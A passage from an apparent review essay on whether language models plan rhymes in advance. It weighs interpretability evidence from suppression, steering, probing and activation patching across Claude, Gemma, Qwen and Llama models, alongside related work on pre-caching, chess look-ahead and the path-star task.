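Suppression avoids most of these problems. Suppose that a feature has natural activity a and writes in direction d, so that it adds a·d to the residual stream. If a researcher sets its activity to c instead, the residual stream changes by

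(c − a) d

The same reasoning applies to a cross-layer feature, which writes to several layers with a direction for each. "Green" is presumably inactive in the carrot couplet, so a is 0 and everything the intervention adds comes from the researcher. For "rabbit" at the line break, a is positive, and setting c to 0 removes only activity the model itself produced. If the line then changes, the model must have been using that activity. No edit to the prompt could remove it in the same way, because the prompt doesn't contain the word "rabbit".

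The researchers didn't supply the new ending, "habit", either. It was already active at the line break when they suppressed "rabbit". This is some evidence that the model plans ahead, but few common words rhyme with "grab it", so a search at the end of the line could also have found "habit".

However, suppression can do more than remove a feature's contribution. In their experiment on the capital of Texas, Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their natural activity. If c = −a, the intervention removes the feature's contribution and then pushes equally far in the opposite direction. That extra push might resemble adding "no rabbits" to the prompt, in which case part of the objection still applies.

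Jacopin's small models are an extreme case. The features he meant to suppress were inactive at the position where steering worked, so "suppressing" them only added another direction. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were active at the line break, so suppressing them did remove something. But a run with c set to exactly 0 would be more convincing than one with an undocumented negative strength.

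The study's best evidence about normal behaviour therefore comes from suppressing the model's own candidates in one couplet. Its causal evidence from many poems comes from the less natural intervention. Suppressing the model's own candidates in a random sample of poems would provide causal evidence about normal behaviour beyond that one couplet.

### One model and selected cases

The researchers behind a project on Manifund, a site for funding research, complained that Anthropic had given only one piece of evidence for one prompt. That is too harsh because it leaves out the 25 poems, but the test of positions and the work on "like" each concern one couplet. Maar and colleagues call the original study qualitative, which seems fair.

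Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published examples as a biased sample. The poetry result is more credible than this might suggest, because they had expected to find improvisation rather than planning. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of their interventions, which made it harder to adjust the labels to fit the results.

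"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, and it mentions two possible explanations. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan. The 70% success rate doesn't show which is right, because a model that planned every rhyme would probably respond to an injected word, but so might a model that had the mechanism and used it only sometimes. If Claude 3.5 Haiku improvises in some poems, late lookup could explain those poems even if it is wrong about the carrot couplet.

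In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examines newer models with a different tool. It reports results mainly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers checked the key ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, the tool finds a direction in the model's activity that tends to make the model write that token, immediately or later. The researchers average this tendency over a thousand texts so that it doesn't depend on one context.

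In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through "crookedly", the tool's top reading across a range of layers was "orange", a word in neither the instruction nor the sentence. In another, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity, and injected "lightning" while it read the message. The model wrote "lightning" only at the point in its reply where it had to report the thought.

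Planning a rhyme would partly require holding a word back until the right moment. But unlike a request for a couplet, these prompts either told the model to keep something in mind or asked it to report what was there. The experiments support the idea that newer Claude models can represent a word well before writing it, or without writing it at all. They don't test whether those models choose their rhymes at the line break, or whether a chosen rhyme affects the words that lead up to it.

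## Does information about a later word mean that the model prepared it?

Much of the evidence that language models look ahead is that later words can be predicted from the models' earlier activity. Hanna and Ameisen's model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 shows that such predictions can succeed even when the model has prepared nothing. The model needs only its current number, n, to write the next one, but a probe that reads n can also calculate the number k steps later, n + 2k. When the model is at 6, the probe could correctly predict 26, ten steps later, although the model has never computed 26.

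Ordinary text also has predictable stretches. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover tokens beyond the next one from the activity at a single position in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the next token is "New" and the one to recover is "York". Their best method transplanted the activity into an unrelated prompt, optimised for the purpose, and let the model continue. It recovered later tokens with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of word pairs.

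The activity therefore contains more information than word pairs could supply. But to write "New" after that sentence, the model has to have identified the place as New York, so it needs no further computation to get "York". The model also had "New" in its input when it produced "York", because the researchers added the tokens it had already generated. Accuracy rose from 26% when the model's confidence in its next token was below 30% to 95% when that confidence was above 90%. Pal and colleagues did not call any of this planning.

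### Probing for a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, did use the word. They trained probes on activity at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
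- whether its answer would be correct
- whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts

The probes did better than chance on all six, and they still worked, though less well, on datasets they had not been trained on. Within each model family, the probes did better on larger models. They also predicted response length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Dong and colleagues treat successful probing as sufficient for "response planning", and conclude that models plan part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt.

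But several of these properties depend heavily on the prompt. A maths problem with many conditions needs many steps, and a hard medical question makes a wrong answer more likely. A model that represents a question as hard contains information about whether its answer will be correct, without having planned a wrong answer. Dong and colleagues accept that they have not shown whether the information influences the response.

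Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. For Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, their probes worked about as well as the original ones. They then replaced the activity in every layer at the prompt's last token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases and kept the original animal in more than 70%.

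The intervention left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the models may have recovered the animal from earlier tokens. But the probes had read the animal from activity at the last token, and that activity had little influence on the choice. The sentences didn't lead up to a particular animal either. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", where "cat" would have fitted just as well. The same objection applies to probes that find a rhyme in a couplet before the model writes it.

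### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Some early information does affect later words, which raises the question of why the model computed it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, which happens to help later as well. "York" in the Madison Square Garden example looks like a breadcrumb.

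The distinction comes from training, which repeatedly changes a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its prediction error. That direction is the gradient. Let ℓⱼ be the error at position j, and let θᵢ be the parameters as the model uses them at position i. All positions share the same parameters, but labelling them separately shows where each part of the gradient comes from:

gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j ≥ i

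The terms with j = i favour computation that improves the prediction at the same position, while the terms with j > i favour computation that improves later predictions, which can use its results through attention. Training cannot encourage pre-caching without the j > i terms.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained a model without the second group, a method they call myopic training. Later positions can still read earlier ones, but training no longer adjusts the earlier positions to help the later ones. If a myopic model predicts as well as a normal one, breadcrumbs are enough. Any difference in their errors, the "myopia gap", measures how much pre-caching helps.

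They first tried this on an artificial task that demands pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

yₙ = zₙ [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) xₙ

With the switch off, the model only has to repeat the current number. With the switch on, it needs the sines of the previous ten numbers, which is too much for a small two-layer network to compute accurately at once. The model does better if it computes sin(10xₙ) at position n and keeps the result for later positions, even though this never helps with yₙ.

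The normally trained models learned to do this. At p = 0.01, their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. The chance that none of the next ten switches is on is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the model computed all these sines even though it would never use most of them. A number and the sine of ten times that number have almost no linear relationship, so when a linear probe found the sine at position n, the model must have computed it.

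On ordinary text, pre-caching made much less difference. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 design from scratch. The normal model had an error of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a model that couldn't read earlier positions 5.33. Reading earlier text therefore reduced the error by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, from breadcrumbs alone.

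They also checked whether preparing for later tokens made the normal model less accurate on the next one. They trained another model to predict only the next token and gave it access to the finished normal model's activity on earlier tokens. Its error was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the normal model's, so preparing for later tokens reduced the normal model's next-token accuracy very little.

The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues do not consider it negligible in the largest. The myopic versions started from normally trained models, so they may have kept some pre-caching, which would make the measured gap too small.

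### Features with no obvious use

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position may also appear at positions where it has no use.

In a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, probes could read the state of squares that made no difference to which moves were legal next. Gradients from the next-move prediction had no measurable role in producing that information. Pre-caching, in which a model computes information for use at later positions, contributed. Circuit sharing, in which a computation learned for some positions also runs at others, apparently contributed more. Likewise, a language model that has learned to compute a word's sound where a rhyme is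 due might also compute it where nothing will use it.

Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories and found a much larger myopia gap than Wu and colleagues had found in GPT-2. The normal models reached an error of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29. The models and texts differ too much for a direct comparison, but small models evidently need pre-caching in some cases.

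However, pre-caching also includes much simpler mechanisms than planning. For example, induction heads rely on an earlier layer's record of preceding tokens, which may be useless when the model stores it. Myopic models failed at a toy task that requires such a mechanism. The large gap on children's stories could therefore come partly from copying earlier names and phrases. By contrast, features for grammar developed about equally well with and without pre-caching.

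For a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split the residual stream into features much as transcoders do for MLP layers. They removed one feature at a time and computed

Q = change in the predictions for later tokens / change in the prediction for the next token

A high Q suggests that the feature exists mainly for later tokens. The researchers then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead, and checked which features the maps used. If pre-caching explained the model's look-ahead, the maps should have relied mostly on features with high Q, but at every distance they relied on those features less than on the others. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and conclude that look-ahead in language models does not arise from implicit planning.

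The result fits what Pal and colleagues found in GPT-J, but the conclusion about planning goes too far. "Rabbit" is seven words after the line break, and a linear map trained on general text would probably learn little about rhymes. The finding is also a correlation across thousands of features, and that correlation would hardly change if a few of them stored plans.

Planning doesn't always require pre-caching, either. In Hanna and Ameisen's accountant example, the representation of "accountant" helps the model choose the next token, "an". Training on that token alone could produce the representation, so it would count as a breadcrumb, yet it also meets both of their conditions for planning. The stored sines show pre-caching without planning. The model prepares them for later, but they are not a goal and do not shape any outputs on the way to one. "Rabbit" at the line break is more likely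 to be pre-cached than "accountant", because it seems to help little in predicting "His".

### Tasks where the first step depends on later ones

When a task can't be done well without looking ahead, training a model to predict the next token favors looking ahead. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compared small language models on an artificial grammar and on finding routes through random graphs. They compressed the activity over the whole prompt into a simple code and did the same for the activity behind each output token. They then measured the mutual information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

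In the grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the route task, it stayed relatively high. For short routes, the prompt activity contained more information about the second node after the start than about the first, perhaps because the model works backwards from the goal. It also contained 7.6 times as much information about a correct route that the model didn't take as about a decoy. For longer routes, this ratio fell to 1.45.

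The node names are arbitrary, so familiar word pairs can't explain these results. But the researchers say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and the model that counts in twos would also score highly on it. The graph in the prompt influences both codes, which could make them related even if the model planned nothing.

Evidence from chess is stronger because it includes interventions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They ran it without the search program that normally explores future positions. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then delivers checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should have important information about h4 before it moves the knight.

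For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. Because Leela is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token, they could then copy activity from the altered board into the original, one square at a time. When they did this in layer 10 for the square of the third move (h4 in the example), the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside that square, the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most influential square on each board lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

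Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5. This did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy, but the evidence that Leela uses the information comes from the interventions.

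This is good evidence that a network can learn to choose a move by representing a later one. It doesn't show that the network stores a plan, because Leela chooses one move at a time and starts again from each new board. Its attention also runs in both directions, unlike a language model's. The researchers kept 22,500 of the original 900,000 puzzles, choosing ones that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. The results were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, so the mechanism may be partly specialised for sacrifices.

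In follow-up work, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports longer look-ahead in Leela, as far as the seventh move, though the strength of the effect depends heavily on the type of puzzle. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. If so, finding the look-ahead mechanism doesn't guarantee that it decides the move.

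### Why next-token training can fail to teach a plan

Training doesn't always produce look-ahead when a task needs it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the path-star task to show this in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. The task uses a graph with several arms of equal length leading out from a central node. The model receives all the links in random order, along with the central node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write out that arm from the centre. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later node has just one link leading onwards. Yet with D arms, standard language models choose the right one no better than chance, or 1 time in D.

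The reason is that during training, the model sees the correct earlier tokens at each step, even if it would have written different ones. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, gives an example in which the correct arm is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. When the model has to predict 59, it has already received 6, and the prompt contains the link from 6 to 59. It can look up every node after 12 this way, but to choose 12, it has to start from 2 and trace the links back through 59 and 6.

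Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. Once the model has learned the lookup, it can learn the backward search only from the first node in each example. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that this decisive token contributes too little of the gradient for the model to learn the search. More data doesn't help because the lookup works on any number of examples.

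Frydenlund found the same failure on graphs with just nine nodes, but he doesn't think it shows that next-token training is inadequate for planning. Models could learn small versions of the task when he hid some of the earlier nodes during training, varied the length of the arms, or picked the target from anywhere along the arm. He thinks these changes work because they break the backward search into easier steps. None of his methods worked well on much larger graphs.

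Frydenlund also had models write out matching pairs of first and last nodes before answering. The models could identify the nodes at each end but usually couldn't match them, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the full task. Matching requires following links but no choices, so he concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the arm, not planning.

Couplets allow a similar shortcut. When a model trains on a human poem, it predicts the rhyme after seeing the poet's own earlier words. If the poet wrote "like a starving" to prepare for "rabbit", the model can find the rhyme at the end without learning to prepare for it. But couplets also provide some training in preparation, because the poet's choice of ending affects many of the earlier words. A model that represents likely endings can predict each of those words a little better. In the path-star task, by contrast, a partly correct search for the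 first node may not improve the model's prediction at all.

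## Is the rhyme stored at the line break or fetched from the rhyme word?

To finish a couplet, a model needs the sound of the first line's last word (the rhyme word) several tokens after reading it. Attention heads near the end of the second line can take that sound directly from the rhyme word, which is late lookup. Alternatively, heads at the line break can copy it there first, and later positions can read the copy. Both routes rely on attention and can produce the same couplet, so a researcher can distinguish them only by changing the activity at either the rhyme word or the line break and leaving the other alone.

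Lindsey and colleagues found that the line break mattered in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they didn't change the sound features at the rhyme word, so they couldn't compare the two routes. Several groups have since made the comparison in open models.

### What probes find at the line break

Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had each model they tested write its own. They then trained linear probes to predict the model's rhyme from its activity at a single position. On ordinary text, similar probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from overall word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better than that.

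Probes at the rhyme word and the line break also did much better than probes at positions in the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, the gap between the line break and the first token after it grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no reliable gap, but the largest model in each family showed one.

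This is weaker evidence for a plan than it looks. A model that has read "fright" will often end the next line with "night" or "light", so a probe that detected only the "fright" at the end of the first line would often guess the rhyme correctly. Ordinary text rarely contains such a strong clue to the word eight tokens ahead, so the comparison with ordinary text doesn't rule this out. Passive accumulation could also explain the signal at the line break, as Ma and Rui acknowledge. They turned to patching to test whether the models use what the probes found.

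### Swapping the rhyme at one position

The experiment used five pairs of prompts that differ only in the rhyme word. The first lines of one pair are "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". The other pairs use doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain. Because the words in each pair are close in meaning, swapping activity between the two prompts changes the rhyme and little else. This partly addresses the concern that a swap copies everything at a position, including the poem's topic.

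The researchers copied activity from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt at one position and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The figures below are for copying activity in all layers at once, and each comes from 100 lines, 20 for each of five prompt pairs.

| Model | New rhyme after a swap at the rhyme word | New rhyme after a swap at the line break |
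|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models that Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B responded clearly to a swap at the line break. In the other 13, the swap produced the new rhyme in at most 7% of lines. Some of those 13 results are uninformative, though. In Qwen3-0.6B, even a swap at the rhyme word worked only 1% of the time, probably because the model hardly rhymes.

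When the researchers swapped one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The rate at that layer ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs. Picking the best of the model's 62 layers probably inflates the figure a little, but the 67% for swapping all layers at once doesn't depend on that choice. A check with steering gave consistent results. Adding the average difference between two rhymes at the line break redirected 85–95% of Gemma-3-27B's lines across layers 30 to 40, and had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

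The claim that the line break carries the rhyme only passively therefore seems right about those two models. Probes can detect the rhyme in the activity at the line break, but changing that activity makes almost no difference to the next line. Jacopin found the same pattern in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. Activity at the line break differed measurably between poems with different rhymes, but replacing it changed hardly any of the poems.

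However, a swap at the line break leaves the original rhyme word in place. A model might use information from both positions and rely on the rhyme word whenever they conflict. The swap would then fail even though the model normally uses some information from the line break. The experiment shows that the line break can't override the rhyme word in these models, which is slightly weaker than showing that the models never use the line break.

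Size alone doesn't explain why Gemma-3-27B is different, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger. Tokenization alone doesn't explain it either. Gemma-3 uses separate tokens for a comma and the newline after it, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 use one token for both, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and don't use the line break. In the 27B model, a swap at the comma, between the rhyme word and the line break, had almost no effect.

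The prompts also contained the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Swapping the activity at positions after the line break never produced the new rhyme, so the models that don't use the line break weren't storing the rhyme at one of these words instead. Later in the second line, those models seem to fetch it from the rhyme word in the first.

### How the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B

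In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, a swap at the rhyme word is very effective. Around layer 30, its effect drops sharply as the effect of a swap at the line break rises. Ma and Rui call this a handoff.

The drop makes sense because a swap in one layer can only affect what later layers read. Attention heads copy information from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, so swapping the word after that doesn't change what they copied. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show no comparable drop, which suggests that positions in the second line keep reading the rhyme word itself in later layers.

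To find which attention heads were responsible, the researchers ranked those in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Three heads gave it between 95% and 99% of their attention. Swapping the output of any single head had no measurable effect, and swapping those three together had almost none, but swapping the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

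They then used path patching to isolate the route from the rhyme word through these heads:

1. They ran the original prompt with only the rhyme word's activity replaced, and recorded what each head wrote at the line break.
2. They ran the original prompt again, unchanged except that the chosen heads wrote those recorded outputs at the line break.

With five heads, this produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the 63% rate from replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. Including more heads eventually made the intervention less effective, and fifteen heads produced the new rhyme in 32% of lines. With only five prompt pairs, these estimates are imprecise, and the interval around the 90% extends past 100%. But the evidence that a small group of heads carries the rhyme to the line break is strong.

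The same kind of swap with MLP layers at the line break never produced the new rhyme, and the 95% upper limit on its success rate was about 4%. Ma and Rui conclude that attention transfers the rhyme information. This is almost certainly true of the copying itself, because MLP layers can't move information between positions. The more interesting question is whether MLP layers at the line break turn the copied sound into candidate words, as seemed to happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

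The null result leaves that open. Swapping only three of the five important heads also did almost nothing, so a component can matter even if swapping it without the others doesn't change the rhyme. When the researchers swapped all five, later MLP layers at the line break could still respond to the new input, so they may have contributed to the 57%. There is no sign of candidate words at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, but this experiment wasn't well suited to finding them.

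The researchers also warn that the rhyme at the line break might influence the model only when someone inserts it artificially. The drop at the rhyme word counts somewhat against this. If the second line normally took its rhyme from the rhyme word in the later layers, changing that word's activity in those layers should still have changed the line. But the second line could take the rhyme directly from the rhyme word in earlier layers.

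### Steering 23 models at two positions

Maar and colleagues compared the same two positions in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme sounds and steered at a single token, sampling 1,000 couplets for each pair of sounds. Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymes. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

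Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B, but the two studies agree about Gemma3 27B and about the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Steering at the line break works on Gemma2 9B but not on the larger Gemma3 12B, so a size threshold doesn't explain the pattern even within Google's models. Steering there works on both responsive models before and after the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so the mechanism seems to arise during the original training on text.

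The studies describe similar results differently. Maar and colleagues count steering at either position as evidence of forward planning, which is partly why they call planning universal. Ma and Rui say that most of their models condition on the rhyme word throughout.

Their description seems to fit the models that respond only at the rhyme word better. Steering there usually works in the lower layers, where the activity probably still represents little more than the word itself. Adding the difference between "pain" rhymes and "sick" rhymes is then close to editing the prompt so that the first line ends in a "pain" rhyme. A model that chose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line would also respond to that edit. Steering at the line break is more informative because a newline has no sound, so the model must have put the rhyme there.

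In Gemma3 27B, Maar and colleagues also blocked attention to the rhyme word, to the line break, or to both. They presumably blocked it only from the second line, since the line break itself has to attend to the rhyme word. The model still rhymed well when they blocked either position alone, but not when they blocked both.

So Gemma3 27B doesn't need the copy at the line break. The handoff could still be right if the line break is the usual source and the rhyme word a backup. A head that can no longer attend to the line break must attend more to other positions, and the rhyme word is an obvious candidate. The result fits equally well with a model that always combines the two. Maar and colleagues suspect that some information normally bypasses the line break, because steering there is slightly less effective than steering at the rhyme word.

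If Claude 3.5 Haiku works similarly, it may have a backup at "grab it" that the original test of positions couldn't detect.

### From a copied sound to a word

After reading the rhyme, the model still has to produce a word that fits it. Maar and colleagues studied this step in the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B. They gave it the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". The second line began "And stood for years, enduring", and the model favoured the ending "every trick". When they steered the model towards "-ain" at the line break, it favoured "sun and rain".

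They then ran the model without steering but gave two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, the outputs that those heads had produced under steering. Let D be the score of "sun" minus the score of "every". D was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering, and 4.61 with only the two heads changed. The two heads therefore recovered

(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 0.89

or 89% of the effect. In three other couplets they recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. In the 66% case, the model still preferred its original continuation, so these heads don't always carry enough of the rhyme to change the word. Four examples are too few to say how often they do.

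Both heads attend to the rhyme word and the line break from every position in the second line, but they significantly affect the next word only at certain positions, usually towards the end. This fits neither strict late lookup, in which the heads would look for the rhyme only at the last word, nor a simple account in which the rhyme guides the whole line. In the example above, the heads influenced "sun", two words before the rhyme, but this doesn't show that such words prepare the rhyme.

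MLP layers 30 to 39 then convert the copied information into predictions of particular words. Replacing those layers' outputs with the ones they had under steering recovered almost the whole effect. The heads therefore seem to copy something more general than a particular word, most likely the rhyme sound.

Evidence from a simpler task supports this. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, researchers asked a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for words that rhyme with a given word. When they swapped components between a prompt about "clean" and one about "track", one attention head had the largest effect on whether the model preferred "keen" or "back", at 0.48 on a scale up to 1. The next largest effect was 0.19. The researchers also looked at which tokens that head made more likely. For "plush" they included an Arabic letter pronounced "sh", and for "clean" a piece of Hindi text pronounced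 "een". Those tokens have no obvious reason to appear near the English words in text, so the head was apparently copying a sound rather than looking up associated words.

The line break in the Gemma models also seems to store a rhyme sound more than a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models towards "light" or "night" specifically, after a first line ending in "tight". They could change a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered between rhyme sounds. They calculated the steering from only a handful of suitable prompts, so a better estimate might have a larger effect. Still, these models seem to store a less specific goal than the word "rabbit" that Lindsey and colleagues reported in Haiku.

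Gemma2 9B seems to store the rhyme sound at the line break only while another rhyme is due. Maar and colleagues found a feature that fires on words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it also fired at the line break after the first line, but not after the second. If attention heads at a line break just copied the sound of the preceding word, the feature should have fired after both lines, because both end in the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B fires on the same rhymes but showed no special activity at the line break, as their steering results would predict.

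They also used the Gemma2 9B feature to steer the rhyme. After a first line ending in "weep", they added the "night" feature at the line break and subtracted a feature for rhymes with "deep". The next line ended in a "night" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts.

### Looking back in Qwen-3

The late lookup sketched earlier requires the model to recognise that a line is about to end. Hanna and Ameisen found a consistent mechanism for this in the larger Qwen-3 models by attributing backwards from the rhyme in up to 100 successful couplets per model.

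Their main example is a couplet by Qwen-3 14B. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model writes "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It shows little sign of planning when it begins the second line. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. These direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features mark that a line has just ended. Attention heads copy the "-ayed" sound from there into the second line, and it stays active until the model writes "laid". The model generally represents such a rhyme through separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, so the retrieved information is again closer to a sound than to a word.

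The attribution graphs alone can't establish the middle step of this explanation. They treat each head's attention pattern as fixed, so they show what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. Hanna and Ameisen had to test that step by intervening.

The researchers first boosted the features for an approaching line end to five times their normal activity, starting a few tokens into the second line. In every model above 0.6 billion parameters, the rhyme came more than two tokens early on average. Some lines rhymed several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". The model can evidently fetch the rhyme whenever these features are strongly active, even if it hasn't finished composing the line.

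They next set the same features to minus five times their normal activity. In the models above 0.6 billion parameters, rhyming accuracy fell below 20% on couplets selected because the models had originally rhymed them correctly. Doing the same to the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect. This is a much stronger change than removing a feature, so it could have disrupted other things as well, but the lines remained fluent.

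Turning down the approaching-end features had reduced some heads' attention to the end of the first line. In a narrower test, the researchers took the five heads with the largest drop and redirected their attention from there to the start of the prompt. Rhyming accuracy fell well below its original 100%, but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than after the interventions on features. These heads therefore carry some of the rhyme information, and other heads or routes probably carry the rest.

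This fits the multi-step version of late lookup well. It also fits Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3 models respond to a swap at the rhyme word but not to one at the line break. The retrieval can start halfway through the line, which is somewhat earlier than the name "late lookup" suggests. Hanna and Ameisen count the rhyme features at the end of the first line as forward planning, because steering them can change the rhyme. Steering produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Hanna and Ameisen found no strong evidence that the words leading up to the new rhyme adapt to it.

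### What "attention carries it" concedes

Attention carries the rhyme in all of these models, but the sceptic's case is stronger for the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. The best current evidence suggests that they fetch the rhyme from the first line's last word while writing the second line, and that the information that probes find at the line break has little or no effect.

The Qwen-3 mechanism involves several intermediate steps that a link between "stayed" and "laid" would not, so direct word association still doesn't explain the rhyme. It is reasonable to call the mechanism statistical in the sense that the model learned it from text.

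The evidence also doesn't show what information the heads carry. By layer 30, the residual stream at the rhyme word contains the results of 29 layers of computation. A model could in principle select "night" while processing "fright" and store that choice at the rhyme word. A later head would then fetch the chosen word from that position, whereas in a simpler model it would fetch only a sound. Swapping all the activity at the rhyme word would change the rhyme in either case. The separate vowel and consonant features make it more likely that the head fetches only a sound in Qwen-3, but Ma and Rui's results for Llama-3.1-70B can't distinguish the two possibilities.

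Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B copy a rhyme sound to the line break, and changing that sound there changes how the next line ends. A sceptic therefore has to accept that the line break does more than collect traces of the previous word, but can still deny that this is a plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. Their definition also requires the stored sound to shape the words before the rhyme, and a model could use it only to choose the rhyme.

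## Why do small open models not reproduce the line-break finding?

Gemma2 9B is the smallest model in which steering at the line break has strongly affected the rhyme. Several smaller models have public transcoders or similar tools, which let researchers follow the original study's method more closely. Three studies of models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters found no sign of a plan at the line break, although one was first presented as a successful replication.

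### A test for planning and improvisation

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted a test that would work on any text, without fixing in advance how far ahead a plan should reach. They split the MLP outputs of Gemma-2-2B into features with sparse autoencoders. Suppose the model is about to write the token yₙ, and yₘ comes later in its output. A feature counts as planning for yₘ if it meets two conditions:

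- **Future-token encoding:** yₘ is among the few tokens that the feature promotes most.
- **Precursor influence:** if researchers subtract a multiple of the feature's direction at an earlier position and let the model continue, yₙ changes, at least one token between yₙ and yₘ changes, and yₘ disappears from the output.

They call it improvisation when a feature promotes yₘ but matters only just before the model writes yₘ. They use the label "can't say" when yₘ already appears in the prompt or when steering turns the output into nonsense.

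Claude 3.5 Haiku's carrot couplet could pass this test at the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which matches the original line up to "was" but then has "a" instead of "like".

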